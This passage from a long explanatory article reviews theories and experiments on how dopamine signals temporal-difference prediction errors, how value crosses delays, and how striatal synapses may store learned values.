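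The larger group also showed no effect in the nucleus accumbens, which casts doubt on the earlier result from 14 people. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the money on offer as well as the effort needed to reach the subgoal. When both kinds of error occurred together, the medial prefrontal cortex reflected only the error about the final goal.

Other studies give the theory some support. Mas-Herrero describes early scanning studies as finding both reward and pseudo-reward errors in the ventral striatum. One of them, by Carlos Diuk and colleagues in 2013, used a gambling game with two levels of choice. Recordings from two monkeys playing a version of the delivery game showed that a small population of neurons in the anterior cingulate responded to subgoal errors. *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* presents a simulated circuit for this kind of learning, but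 lists the delivery and gambling experiments as results the circuit has yet to reproduce.

Brain scans measure changes in blood oxygen, so they cannot show that dopamine carries these errors. Because the players also knew from the start where the package was and how to reach it, the experiments could not test the most useful part of the theory, that an error about a subgoal trains the steps that lead to it.

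### Progress towards a chosen goal

O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, proposed that people weigh costs and benefits carefully when choosing a goal, but care most about progress once they have committed to it. Each bit of progress releases dopamine, which reinforces the action or subgoal that produced it. This would explain why a person can spend hours on a game of solitaire that seemed barely worth starting.

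The goal lasts from the choice to the result, probably for no more than a few days, so people have to pursue more distant aims through goals of this size. The goal links a desired outcome to a plan of action and a way of perceiving progress, such as seeing how many cards are left to sort. If progress stops for long enough, the person tries another strategy and may eventually give up. The brain also keeps a more balanced record of what the activity required and achieved. That record affects the next choice, which is why people put off packing for a trip even though it did not feel especially hard last time.

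In this theory, steady progress brings a steady supply of dopamine, whereas in TD learning, progress that the learner fully expects brings no prediction error. The two are compatible if progress is always a little uncertain, as it is in solitaire, but their predictions should differ for a person who files a stack of papers at a perfectly predictable rate. The scanner experiment with changing sums of money also fits the theory poorly. O'Reilly and colleagues expect the goal with the nearest end to dominate, but in that experiment the more distant goal did, at least in the medial prefrontal cortex.

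They started from everyday life, including the first author's children and their Lego. They also built a computer model of the brain areas involved, which shows that the principles can work together in one system, but not that people's brains use them.

### A thought that lasts until the reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, proposes a different way that value might cross long intervals. He revised the proposal several times in 2026. It starts with a *short-term predictor*, a learning circuit that tries to predict a signal about 0.3 seconds before it arrives. Byrnes turns this into a *long-term predictor* by feeding its output back into its own training signal.

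His first example is digestion. The predictor receives information about what the animal is perceiving, doing and planning, and its output suggests how much digestive enzyme to make. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem control a switch with two settings:

- In *override* mode, they ignore the suggestion and set the amount themselves, for instance when there is food in the mouth and too little enzyme to digest it. The predictor learns that it should already have been suggesting this amount.
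- In *defer-to-predictor* mode, they have no good evidence either way, so they accept the suggestion. The predictor's output now becomes the correct answer for its output a moment ago.

In override mode, the target for Pₜ, the prediction at time t, is the true signal Rₜ₊₁. In the other mode, the target is the next prediction, Pₜ₊₁. Using a later prediction as the target is called bootstrapping. The two predictions match if nothing changes between them, so there is nothing to learn. If the animal learns something new in between, the earlier prediction moves towards the later, better-informed one.

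While the circuits defer, however, a constant prediction produces no error to correct it, even if it is wrong. Discounting would gradually shrink a groundless prediction to zero, but Byrnes's simplified circuit doesn't include discounting. He therefore adds an innate rule that switches the circuit to override when the body has been making enzymes for a long time without food arriving.

Byrnes sees the same process in a story that the psychiatrist David Burns tells about himself. As a schoolboy with a fear of heights, Burns stood terrified at the top of a 12-foot ladder for about 15 minutes, until the fear suddenly vanished. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit finally overrode the prediction of danger, and the predictor learned from the correction. Most theories of how fear fades would also predict that staying on the ladder helps, though perhaps not so abruptly.

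For decisions, the predicted signal is *valence*, which marks how good or bad the current thought or plan is. Byrnes gives the example of sitting downstairs, feeling cold, and thinking of a cosy sweater in the bedroom. The warmth and feel of the sweater will eventually cause innate circuits to override the predictor with a positive signal. During the 30 seconds it takes to go upstairs, those circuits receive no signal that anything good is happening, so they use the predictor's positive prediction, which keeps him climbing.

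In TD learning, value moves back only one step per attempt. If each step lasts 0.3 seconds, value would need roughly ten million attempts to move back a month, yet people can plan a holiday a month ahead with far less experience. Byrnes's explanation is that the thought of the plan is active both in advance and at the moment of reward. A person thinks "I'm getting lunch" on the bus to the restaurant and still has that thought at the first bite of the sandwich. Once the predictor learns, perhaps after a single lunch, that this thought goes with food, that learning also applies on the bus.

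For example, suppose the predictor adds up the weights of whatever is active and splits each correction equally among them. The trip passes through the living room, the stairs and the bedroom, and the sweater gives a true signal of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first trip adds 0.25 to the weight of "in the bedroom" and 0.25 to the weight of "getting my sweater". The next time the thought of getting my sweater comes up in the living room, the prediction is already 0.25. A predictor with weights only for places would give the living room no value until the third trip.

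An eligibility trace can do this too, but the one that Lehmann and colleagues measured lasted only about ten seconds, while a thought can last as long as someone keeps it in mind. The idea somewhat resembles the old finding that animals learn better over a delay when the same stimuli fill the interval, except that here the stimulus is a thought.

The learner can use a lasting thought to learn that the plan is good, but not which parts of it helped. The thought's weight is the same in the living room and on the stairs, so it does not make climbing better than standing still and thinking about the sweater. That difference has to come from something else, such as a model of what leads where, or ordinary TD learning between places. A thought can also gain weight without being useful. If a tune was in his head the whole way up, it would gain as much value as the plan.

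Interruptions cause another problem for ordinary TD learning. Byrnes describes doing mathematics homework and wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation when an alarm reminds him of an appointment. TD learning would move the value of the square-root idea towards the value of leaving for the appointment, even though the two are unrelated. He proposes that the brain briefly sets its learning rate to zero at such moments, so that the idea keeps its value and he can return to it later.

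The same reasoning suggests how a plan can have value before anyone has tried it. In an earlier essay, Byrnes describes eating *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cake, and liking it far more than he expected. One bite gave value to the thought of eating that cake. The more strongly a later thought implies eating the cake again, the more of this value it gets. Suppose an idle memory of the cake is worth 0.1, a vague hope of getting one is worth 0.3, and a workable plan to order one for Saturday is worth 0.8. Moving from the memory to the hope gives an error of 0.2, and moving from the hope to the plan gives 0.5, so each improvement strengthens the better thought. Byrnes says he has no rigorous model for this step.

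He also admits that he has worked through the predictor's circuit only in his head, without simulating it. He argues that the predictor would be useful to an animal, could have evolved from something very simple, and fits what is known about brain anatomy and conditioning, but he does not claim decisive evidence. A simulation could at least show whether the predictor reliably gives credit to the plan instead of the tune.

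### The next reward or the sum of rewards

Textbook value is the expected sum of all future rewards. Byrnes's predictor estimates only the next override, because an override replaces the prediction as the target instead of being added to it. The two are the same in a game like Go, which has one reward at the end, but they differ when there are several rewards along the way. When the earlier robot earned 2 for unlocking the door as well as 10 at the charger, holding the key was worth 11. A learner that predicts only the next reward values holding the key at 2, and would prefer any action that immediately earned 3.

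Byrnes nevertheless thinks the brain is closer to predicting the next reward. He points out that the pain of a stubbed toe sometimes lasts 20 seconds and sometimes 40, but he does not think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he could not say which it had been. If the brain summed rewards over time, the extra 20 seconds would normally count. He concedes that they need not count if the reward signal itself depends on what the brain already expects, in which case either scheme can behave like the other.

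Byrnes also imagines a jelly bean that is delicious now but will cause a monster to bite his arm off tomorrow. If his brain added up future rewards, he would refuse it. He says he would also refuse it if his brain predicted only the next reward, even though the taste comes first, because he is thinking about tomorrow and the thought of the monster makes the whole plan seem bad. This works only if the monster comes to mind, whereas a learner that stored the sum could avoid the jelly bean without remembering why. Byrnes considers the difference fairly unimportant and suspects that the brain does something in between.

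### Valuing abstract subgoals

Seth Herd, a computational neuroscientist and one of O'Reilly's co-authors, has proposed that the brain's critic can attach value to almost any idea a person can form. In his account, the idea of writing a function can have value for a programmer who expects neither food nor a finished program that day, because the critic has learned that completing such a piece usually leads to something good. Finishing the function then gives a signal that can train whatever led up to it. The idea of breaking a problem into parts could gain value in the same way. Herd thinks deeply held values such as freedom differ from passing subgoals mainly in how much worth the critic gives them, and in how many situations.

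This would solve a practical problem in planning. People rarely think a plan through all the way to a material reward. They look a few steps ahead and evaluate the result, much as Samuel's checkers program did. A critic that could evaluate abstract results would let them do this in programming or politics as well as in board games. The neuroscientist Read Montague made a similar suggestion in a 2006 book, where he called it a human superpower to be able to treat nearly anything as a reward.

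Herd himself raises the main objection, which is that if an idea can produce a reward signal, a person could get the signal just by having the idea. Someone could daydream about a finished program all day and never write it. Herd thinks the critic can learn to tell imagining from doing. Rats can learn that a red light predicts food except when a blue light comes on with it, and the feeling of imagining something might cancel a prediction in the same way. Real rewards also give a stronger signal than imagined ones. A hunter who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat will be hungry in the evening, and the hunger should lower the value of daydreaming.

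One reader doubted that the experiments with lights offer a realistic solution. He didn't think such an open-ended critic was likely to work at all, because any gap between imagined and real success would let the system spiral out of control. He preferred a critic tied to basic needs and a built-in desire for social contact, though he granted that groups can also go wrong when their members endlessly approve of one another.

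TD learning offers a partial answer that does not require the brain to recognise a daydream. Starting to think about success may give a positive error, but when the thought ends and nothing has changed, the value falls again and the error is negative. Returning to the starting point therefore brings no net gain, as with the added terms in Goal-Space Planning. This works only if the brain learns from the fall as well as the rise. Byrnes proposes that an interruption should sometimes set the learning rate to zero. If that happened as the value fell, the daydream could keep its gain.

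Another reader questioned whether the critic contains a person's preferences at all. Someone who has never tried heroin may have no wish to, even though it would strongly excite their reward system. On this view, the preference is in the actor and results from everything the person has learned to do and avoid. Herd agreed that the actor controls much of behaviour, but replied that the critic trained it. He added that when people think ahead, the critic also evaluates the consequences they foresee, so the prospect of addiction can outweigh the expected pleasure.

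Herd suggests that if an AI system stored its preferences in a separate critic, its developers could inspect and change its aims in one place. This would work only if the critic really governed what the system did.

The evidence for the proposal comes mostly from much simpler cases. Dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to the chance to learn early how much water the monkeys will get, even though knowing does not change the amount. In people, money and social approval produce similar patterns in brain scans. Nobody has recorded dopamine neurons while a person finished writing a function. Herd acknowledges that he is extrapolating, because researchers rarely put electrodes into human brains and animals do not write programs.

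## Dopamine responses while a cue acquires value

Most of the brain's dopamine neurons lie in the midbrain. Many of them send signals along their axons to the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The idea that these neurons signal something like a TD error came from recordings of how their firing changes while an animal learns that a cue, such as a light or a smell, comes before a reward.

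### What TD learning predicts

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, and a drop of juice worth 1 follows three seconds later. A TD(0) learner treats each second of the wait as a separate state. With no discounting and a learning rate of 0.5, it makes these errors:

| Trial | Light comes on | 1 second later | 2 seconds later | Juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
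| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The prediction error first occurs at the juice, then moves back through the wait to the light. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, describe the same progression for any cue that comes a fixed time before a reward. The errors on each trial add up to 1, because a value that raises the error at one moment lowers it by the same amount at the next. When the error at the juice shrinks, the errors earlier in the trial must therefore grow by the same total.

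The prediction error stops moving backward at the light because nothing predicts when the light will come on, so the time before it keeps a value near zero. If a tone always came two seconds before the light, the error would move back to the tone. TD learning thus predicts a dopamine response to the earliest reliable cue.

The model also predicts that if the juice fails to come after training, the error is −1 when the juice normally arrives, because the learner expects 1 and gets 0. If the juice comes a second late, the error is −1 at the usual time and 1 a second later.

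### Single neurons in monkeys

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys while the animals learned simple tasks. In one task, a monkey received juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The neurons now fired a burst at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey did not get the expected juice, the neurons fired less than usual at about the time the juice should have come.

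Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared these results with TD learning in a 1997 paper, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. They pointed out that the TD error follows the same pattern. It is positive when a reward is unexpected, positive at the cue after learning, and negative when an expected reward is missing. Nothing happens in the outside world when the neurons' firing dips, so they can only be responding to the animal's expectation of when the juice would come.

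*Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013), a review of this and later work, reports that 75–80% of dopamine neurons respond to unpredicted food or drink, and 60–75% respond in a similar way to cues that predict it. The burst begins within a tenth of a second, lasts less than two tenths, and can triple the firing rate. Firing can fall much less than it can rise, because the neurons fire only three to five times a second at rest, so the size of a negative error is reflected mainly in how long they stay quiet.

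Regular pairing with reward is not enough to make dopamine neurons treat a stimulus as a predictor of reward. Schultz's group tested this with a procedure called *blocking*. A monkey first learned that one stimulus predicted juice. The researchers then repeatedly presented a new stimulus together with the old one, followed by the same juice. Because the monkey already expected the juice, there was no prediction error from which to learn the new stimulus's value. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reports that the neurons later behaved as if the new stimulus predicted nothing. They did not dip when no juice followed it, and they fired a burst when juice did.

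The response to a cue also depends on how much reward the cue predicts. In *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, monkeys saw new pictures that gave them a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of a large drink instead of a small one. Dopamine neurons' responses came to reflect the value of each picture as the monkeys learned it.

### Cues that predict other cues

These experiments involve a single step, from a cue to a reward. In back-chaining, a cue must also gain value by leading to another cue. In a version of the lever task, Schultz's group added an instruction light one second before the light that signaled the monkey to reach. After training, the neurons responded to the instruction light and no longer to the second light. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005) describes this transfer to the earliest predictive cue as a common finding.

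However, juice followed the instruction light by a few seconds. A learner with a long eligibility trace could have linked that light directly to the juice, without using the value of the second light. One way to separate these explanations is to never follow the first cue with a reward.

*Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* describes an experiment in which rats first learned that cue A led to cue B, with no reward. Later, in a stage without A, they learned that B led to a reward. TD learning gives A no value, because B was worth nothing when it followed A. Yet the dopamine neurons responded to A afterwards, so their responses must have reflected a value that the rats inferred by combining what they learned in the two stages.

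A dopamine response to a cue that predicts another cue is not enough to show that value moved back by TD learning. The order in which values change is better evidence. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals (2023)* reports an experiment that measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens while rats ran freely through a maze whose rewards kept changing. As a rat ran towards a reward, the dopamine level at each place reflected the value of that place. The researchers found that two processes changed these values. Value moved back progressively along the path the rat had taken, as TD learning predicts. Values also changed throughout the maze in a way that suggested the rat was using a model of its layout.

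The maze is probably the closest match to the earlier example of a corridor, a key and a door, since most places in it contain no reward. But the result also means dopamine can signal values computed from a model, as well as values that have spread back one step at a time.

### Three rewards in a row

In *Dopamine neurons learn to encode the long-term value of multiple future rewards*, Enomoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011) tested whether dopamine neurons respond to the discounted sum of future rewards or only to the next one.

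They trained Japanese monkeys on a task with three targets, one of which gave a reward. A monkey had to find it by trial and error, then choose it again on the next two trials for two more rewards. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals*, a later paper from the same laboratory, gives the success rates. The monkeys found the target on 17–33% of first attempts, 47–50% of second attempts and 76–89% of third attempts. The third-attempt rate is below 100% because the monkeys sometimes went back to a target that had already failed. Once they had found the right target, they almost always got a reward on the next trial.

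The table below gives the values for a monkey that never repeats a failed choice. Each reward is worth 1, and a reward one trial later counts for 70% as much, a figure chosen only for illustration. The calculation ignores anything after the third reward.

| Trial | Chance of reward on this trial | Discounted sum of rewards to come |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 33% | 1.60 |
| Second attempt | 50% | 1.86 |
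| Third attempt | 100% | 2.19 |
| After one reward | 100% | 1.70 |
| After two rewards | 100% | 1.00 |

Enomoto and colleagues found that the neurons' response to the signal that started each trial rose during the search and then fell. After the first and second rewards, the response became weaker even though the next reward was almost certain. The response should follow this pattern if the neurons responded to the sum, whereas it should rise and then stay high if they responded only to the chance of reward on the current trial.

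The neurons also responded to the beeps that signaled whether the monkey's choice was right. In the example, finding the target on the first attempt gives an error of 1 + 0.7 × 1.70 − 1.60, or about 0.59. This error includes the first reward and the two later ones that the monkey can now expect. A wrong choice gives an error of 0.7 × 1.86 − 1.60, or about −0.30, which is fairly small because the monkey still has a good chance of finding the target later. The recorded responses followed errors of this kind. In 2013, Schultz described the result as the most complete match between dopamine and TD learning so far.

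A monkey that knows the schedule already knows what kind of trial is coming, so the match at the start of each trial needs explaining. If the monkey cannot tell exactly when the trial will begin, the start signal still produces a positive prediction error because it ends the wait. That error should be larger when more reward lies ahead.

This experiment counts against Steven Byrnes's suggestion that the brain mainly predicts the next reward instead of the sum of future rewards. Enomoto notes, in a short Japanese summary of the work, that the pattern appeared only after the monkeys had mastered the schedule of rewards. The response might also weaken because a monkey becomes less thirsty with each drink, but thirst alone does not easily explain this timing.

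The monkeys needed about six to ten months of training to perform the task well, so the recordings are better evidence of what the neurons respond to after learning than of how value spreads backward during it.

### Does the error pass through the wait?

In the table of TD errors for the light and the juice, the error occurs in the middle of the wait for several trials. For many years, researchers did not see this pattern in dopamine neurons. Schultz wrote in 2010 that the response to the reward gradually shrinks while the response to the cue grows, and that no response moves through the time between them.

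Pan, Schmidt and colleagues (2005), in *Dopamine Cells Respond to Predicted Events during Classical Conditioning*, recorded single dopamine neurons in awake rats. The neurons began to respond to the cue while they were still responding to the reward, at least early in training. TD(0) has trouble producing both responses together. If the wait between cue and reward contains 20 states and the learning rate is 0.5, the cue first produces an error on trial 21, when the error at the reward has fallen to about a millionth of its original size. A lower learning rate would make the reward error shrink more slowly, but would make the cue's first response even smaller.

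An eligibility trace solves the problem. If λ is 0.9 in the example with the light and the juice, the first drop of juice gives all three states some value. These are the errors on the second trial:

| Method | Light comes on | 1 second later | 2 seconds later | Juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TD with λ = 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Most of the prediction error moves directly from the juice to the light, with little appearing in between. Pan and colleagues could match their recordings only with a model that combined long-lasting traces with a low learning rate. O'Reilly (2007) also describes a period of responses to both cue and reward as typical.

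Niv and colleagues thought that another experiment might already have revealed prediction errors in the middle of the wait, without anyone recognising them. Christopher Fiorillo and colleagues had shown monkeys five pictures, each followed two seconds later by juice with a probability of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Averaged over many trials, dopamine neurons' firing rose during the wait, and it rose most when the chance of juice was 50%. Fiorillo's group suggested that the rise signalled uncertainty.

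In Niv and colleagues' explanation, every outcome is a surprise when the chance of reward is 50%, so new positive and negative errors keep arising at the end of the wait and moving earlier on later trials. Errors of 0.5 and −0.5 should average zero, but dopamine neurons can raise their firing much more than they can lower it. If a negative error has only a sixth of the effect of a positive one on firing, the average is about 0.21. The apparent rise could therefore come from averaging separate errors that move back through the wait. The existing averages could not show whether this explanation was right. Testing it would require recording many neurons on the same trial, where Niv and colleagues expected scattered bursts and dips instead of a smooth rise.

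In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) gave mice a smell for one second, then water one second after the smell ended. They measured activity in dopamine axons through optical fibres in several parts of the striatum, using a protein that glows more brightly when the axons are active. In the ventral striatum, the response to the predicted water fell within a single session, but the response to the smell took weeks to develop fully.

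If dopamine carries a TD error, the part of the dopamine response to water that disappeared should have appeared earlier. Menegas and colleagues did not see it clearly during the wait before the water. It may have been too small and spread out to detect. Or the brain may learn to expect the water by one process and learn the value of the smell by a slower one, so the responses to the water and the smell could change at different rates.

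Dopamine responses to a new smell also differed between brain regions. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine axons responded strongly before the mice had learned anything about the smell, and this response then declined. Dopamine axons in the ventral striatum did not respond to a new smell until water had followed it. A recording that mixed the two regions could make a cue appear to have value from the first trial.

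### A shift of four thousandths of a second

Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, looked for the missing backward shift by increasing the delay between the smell and the water. They measured dopamine in the ventral striatum of mice that had never done the task, using a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it.

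Early in training, dopamine rose shortly before the water arrived. As training went on, the peak moved towards the smell by an average of about 4 milliseconds per trial, or about one second per 250 trials. In every mouse, both the peak and the start of the rise shifted earlier.

The shift was faster in mice that already had more than 12 days of training. As these mice learned that a familiar smell, which had predicted nothing, now came before water, the dopamine response moved back from the water toward the smell during the first session. A similar shift occurred when the smell had previously come before an unpleasant puff of air.

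Movement can disturb optical measurements, so the researchers checked whether licking could explain the results. The mice's licking in anticipation of the water usually peaked almost 0.9 seconds after dopamine did, and this peak did not move earlier during training. The signal from a control fluorescent protein that does not respond to neural activity also showed no consistent shift.

The published version, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022), reported the shift in both dopamine cell activity and dopamine release.

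Amo and colleagues give several reasons why earlier experiments could have missed the dopamine peak's backward movement towards the cue. Mice learn at different speeds, so averaging over animals can blur the movement. If the delay between cue and reward is short, the peak has little distance to travel. Trained animals may also treat a new smell as similar to one that came before water. In their recordings of trained mice learning a new smell, dopamine rose as soon as the smell appeared, and a separate, later peak moved back towards it, so anyone who looked only at the largest peak could have missed the later one.

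The measurement method probably matters too. An electrode records each impulse separately, so a small error spread over a second or more may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in firing. The fluorescent proteins respond more slowly and add up activity over time. In Amo and colleagues' simulations, this slow summing made the small moving error of a learner with traces much easier to see, but did not create one for a Monte Carlo learner, which does not bootstrap.

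This helps to reconcile the results from the mice with those from Pan and colleagues' rats. A learner with a long trace should respond to both cue and reward at the same stage of training, as the rats did, and should also show a small error moving through the wait, as the mice did. The moving error is evidence of bootstrapping, and the early response to the cue is evidence of a trace. The slowly growing cue response that Menegas and colleagues found fits less well, because a long trace should make the cue response grow about as fast as the reward response shrinks.

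The brain may need both mechanisms because its traces are short. *The superior colliculus gates dopamine responses to conditioned stimuli* proposes that a flash of light leaves a brief trace in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that responds to visual events, and that a reward must come within two seconds to act on this trace. Lehmann and colleagues inferred a longer trace, of about ten seconds, from people's choices. A reward that came a minute after a cue would be too late for either trace to link the two directly, so value would have to pass through something in between.

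### A related signal in people

Researchers can rarely record dopamine neurons in healthy people, but they can measure voltages on the scalp with an electroencephalogram, or EEG. About a quarter of a second after unexpected good news, the voltage over the front and middle of the head becomes more positive, a change called the *reward positivity*. It probably comes from the midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, and several lines of evidence suggest that dopamine affects it.

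Gao, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*, asked whether the reward positivity moves from the result of a choice to the cue before it. They analysed recordings from 73 adults who made 240 choices between pairs of symbols. In one pair, the better symbol was correct 80% of the time, and in the other 70%. Participants had to learn from feedback which symbol was better, and they picked it on 75% of trials in the first half of training and 83% in the second.

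In the first half, the voltage was about 1.5 microvolts more positive after "Correct" than after "Incorrect". In the second half, the difference was about 0.6 microvolts and no longer statistically reliable. Meanwhile, the voltage when the symbols appeared became about 1.2 microvolts more positive. Gao and colleagues concluded that the reward positivity had moved from the feedback to the symbols.

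Gao and colleagues also expected the shift to be greater in people who learned faster. They report in their summary that it was, but the change at the symbols was larger in the slow learners, at about 1.6 microvolts compared with 0.7 in the fast learners. They suggest that the fast learners had already completed most of the shift early in the first half, when they were choosing correctly about 90% of the time. This is plausible, but the fast learners showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of feedback in either half, so the averages provide no direct evidence that their signal started at the feedback.

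Some of the change at the symbols could also have come from seeing them many times rather than from learning their value. It is hard to tell how much, because every pair offered a good chance of success, so there were no symbols that stayed worthless throughout training to compare against. An EEG also measures dopamine only indirectly, through voltages in the cortex that have many other causes. Gao and colleagues compared two halves of training at only two moments in each trial, so their results cannot show whether the signal passed through the time between the symbols and the feedback.

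## How dopamine changes learned values in the basal ganglia

The activity of dopamine neurons behaves much like a TD error, but recordings alone can't show that it changes what an animal has learned. If it does, the learned values must be stored somewhere dopamine can reach. Most proposals place them in the *synapses* (connections between nerve cells) that carry information from the cortex to the striatum.

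### A loop through the striatum

Cells in the cortex fire in patterns that reflect the animal's current situation, such as a tone it can hear or a place it can see. Starkweather and Uchida suggest that these patterns supply the features xᵢ of a TD learner, and that the strengths of the synapses from cortex to striatum may be its weights wᵢ. The value of the situation is then a weighted sum:

V = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

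The striatum's output reaches the midbrain dopamine neurons, partly directly and partly through other structures, and helps determine the error δ. The dopamine neurons' axons carry δ back to the striatum, where it changes each weight:

Δwᵢ = αδxᵢ

When a tone whose synapses have already been strengthened starts, the estimated value jumps and the prediction error, δ, is positive. If a light came on just before the tone, the light's synapses were active a moment ago, so this error can strengthen them too.

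A single dopamine neuron's axon can reach tens of thousands of cells in a rat's striatum, so it can't deliver a separate error signal to each synapse. Each synapse must therefore retain some trace of its own recent activity.

### Input, output and dopamine

In the *three-factor rule*, a synapse changes only if it receives input from the cortex, the striatal cell fires, and dopamine follows. The first two factors leave a fading trace at the synapse, and dopamine turns the trace into a lasting change:

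eᵢ ← ρeᵢ + xᵢy

Δwᵢ = ηδeᵢ

Here y is the firing of the striatal cell, ρ sets how fast each synapse's eligibility trace fades, and η is a learning rate. If the trace halved every second, a synapse active one second before the dopamine would change half as much as one active just before it, and a silent synapse would not change.

The order of input and output also affects how a synapse changes. In slices of rat brain, synapses grew stronger when the striatal cell fired 10 milliseconds after the cortical input, and weaker when it fired 30 milliseconds before it. Neither change occurred when drugs blocked the dopamine receptors.

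Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, measured how long a synapse remains ready for dopamine. They used light to release glutamate, the messenger that cortical cells use, at single *spines*, the small bumps on a nerve cell where most of these synapses sit. According to the review *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, they made the cell fire three times immediately after each release. They repeated this pairing ten times in about a second and stimulated the dopamine fibres for about 0.3 seconds, at various delays. After 15 rounds, they measured the spine's volume, which indicates the strength of its synapse.

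Dopamine made the spines grow only if it came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate. Yagishita and colleagues measured this delay from the start of the one-second pairing, so the window closes about one second after the pairing ends, which is how the delay is given in the review. The limit comes from an enzyme that quickly breaks down cyclic AMP, a molecule the cell needs to enlarge the spine. Outside the window, too little cyclic AMP builds up.

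This is direct evidence for a trace at the synapse, though only in a slice of tissue. The trace is short compared with the ten seconds that Lehmann and colleagues inferred from people's choices.

### D1 and D2 cells

Most of the striatum's output cells belong to one of two types, named after their main dopamine receptor. D1 cells tend to promote movement and D2 cells tend to suppress it. Dopamine raises cyclic AMP in D1 cells and lowers it in D2 cells, so it should have opposite effects on their synapses. In the standard account, a dopamine burst strengthens recently active synapses on D1 cells and weakens those on D2 cells, and a dip does the reverse. In this account, when an action turns out well, D1 cells promote it more and D2 cells suppress it less the next time.

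The evidence is stronger for bursts than for dips. Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, describe the window of a few seconds as a property of D1 cells. Drugs that block D1 receptors also stop animals from retaining what they have learned about a cue, even when given after training, according to *A Framework for Understanding the Emerging Role of Corticolimbic-Ventral Striatal Networks*. Drugs given after training can't have this effect by making the animals slower or less interested during it.

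Yusuke Iino, Yagishita and colleagues reported in 2020 that a pause in dopamine allowed spines on D2 cells to grow. Mice needed this process to learn that a tone resembling a rewarded one brought no reward. D2 cells could be especially sensitive to a brief absence of dopamine, which may partly make up for how little dopamine neurons can lower their firing. D1 and D2 cells both become active when a mouse starts to move, perhaps because the D2 cells are suppressing competing movements, so it is too simple to describe one type as an accelerator and the other as a brake.

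### Where the actor and critic might be

Dopamine reaches the whole striatum, so the same signal could train both an actor and a critic there, but researchers disagree about which cells play each role.

James Houk, James Adams and Andrew Barto proposed in 1995 that the critic lies in the *striosomes* and the actor in the tissue around them. Striosomes are small patches scattered through the striatum that connect to dopamine neurons. Daphna Joel, Yael Niv and Eytan Ruppin objected in 2002 that the connections in such models of the critic did not match the known anatomy.

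Another proposal puts the critic in the ventral striatum and the actor in the dorsal striatum. In a 2004 brain-scanning study by John O'Doherty and colleagues, activity in the ventral striatum correlated with prediction errors whether or not people could choose between cues, while activity in part of the dorsal striatum did so only when they could choose. The proposal predicts this difference, because an actor has nothing to learn from a reward that didn't depend on its actions.

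The measured plasticity rule fits this division less well. A critic can learn from cortical input and dopamine alone, while an actor also needs the third factor, the cell's own firing, to record which action the animal took. But Yagishita and colleagues paired input with firing in cells of the nucleus accumbens, which this proposal assigns to the critic.

The brain may instead learn action values, without a critic of this kind. Suppose an animal sees two options, worth 1 and 0.2, and picks the better one 75% of the time. When it is about to pick the worse one, a critic that stores state values gives a value of 0.8, SARSA gives 0.2 and Q-learning gives 1. Genela Morris and colleagues reported in 2006 that the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys reflected the value of the option the monkey was about to choose, as in SARSA. A year later, Matthew Roesch and colleagues found that in rats it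 reflected the value of the better option, whichever one the rat chose, as in Q-learning. The species and tasks differed, so the two results do not establish which method brains use.

### How neurons could subtract

To compute a TD error, dopamine neurons need information about reward and about how value has just changed. One proposal is that the same value signal reaches them twice, first as excitation and a moment later as inhibition. Suppose a cue predicts juice worth 1, with no discounting:

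| Moment | Excitation from value | Delayed inhibition | Reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue starts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| During the wait | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice arrives | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The striatum's output cells are inhibitory, so they could inhibit dopamine neurons directly or excite them indirectly by inhibiting other cells that normally suppress them. The scheme works only if the inhibition lags by the right amount and ends when the value does.

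In 2015, Neir Eshel, Uchida and colleagues tested in mice whether expectation subtracts from the dopamine response to a reward or divides it. They gave drops of water of different sizes, some unexpectedly and some after a smell that predicted water. Expectation reduced the response by about the same amount whatever the size of the drop, which matches subtraction. For example, if an unexpected large drop adds 10 impulses per second and a small one adds 4, expectation might reduce these to 7 and 1. Division would have reduced them in proportion, say to 5 and 2.

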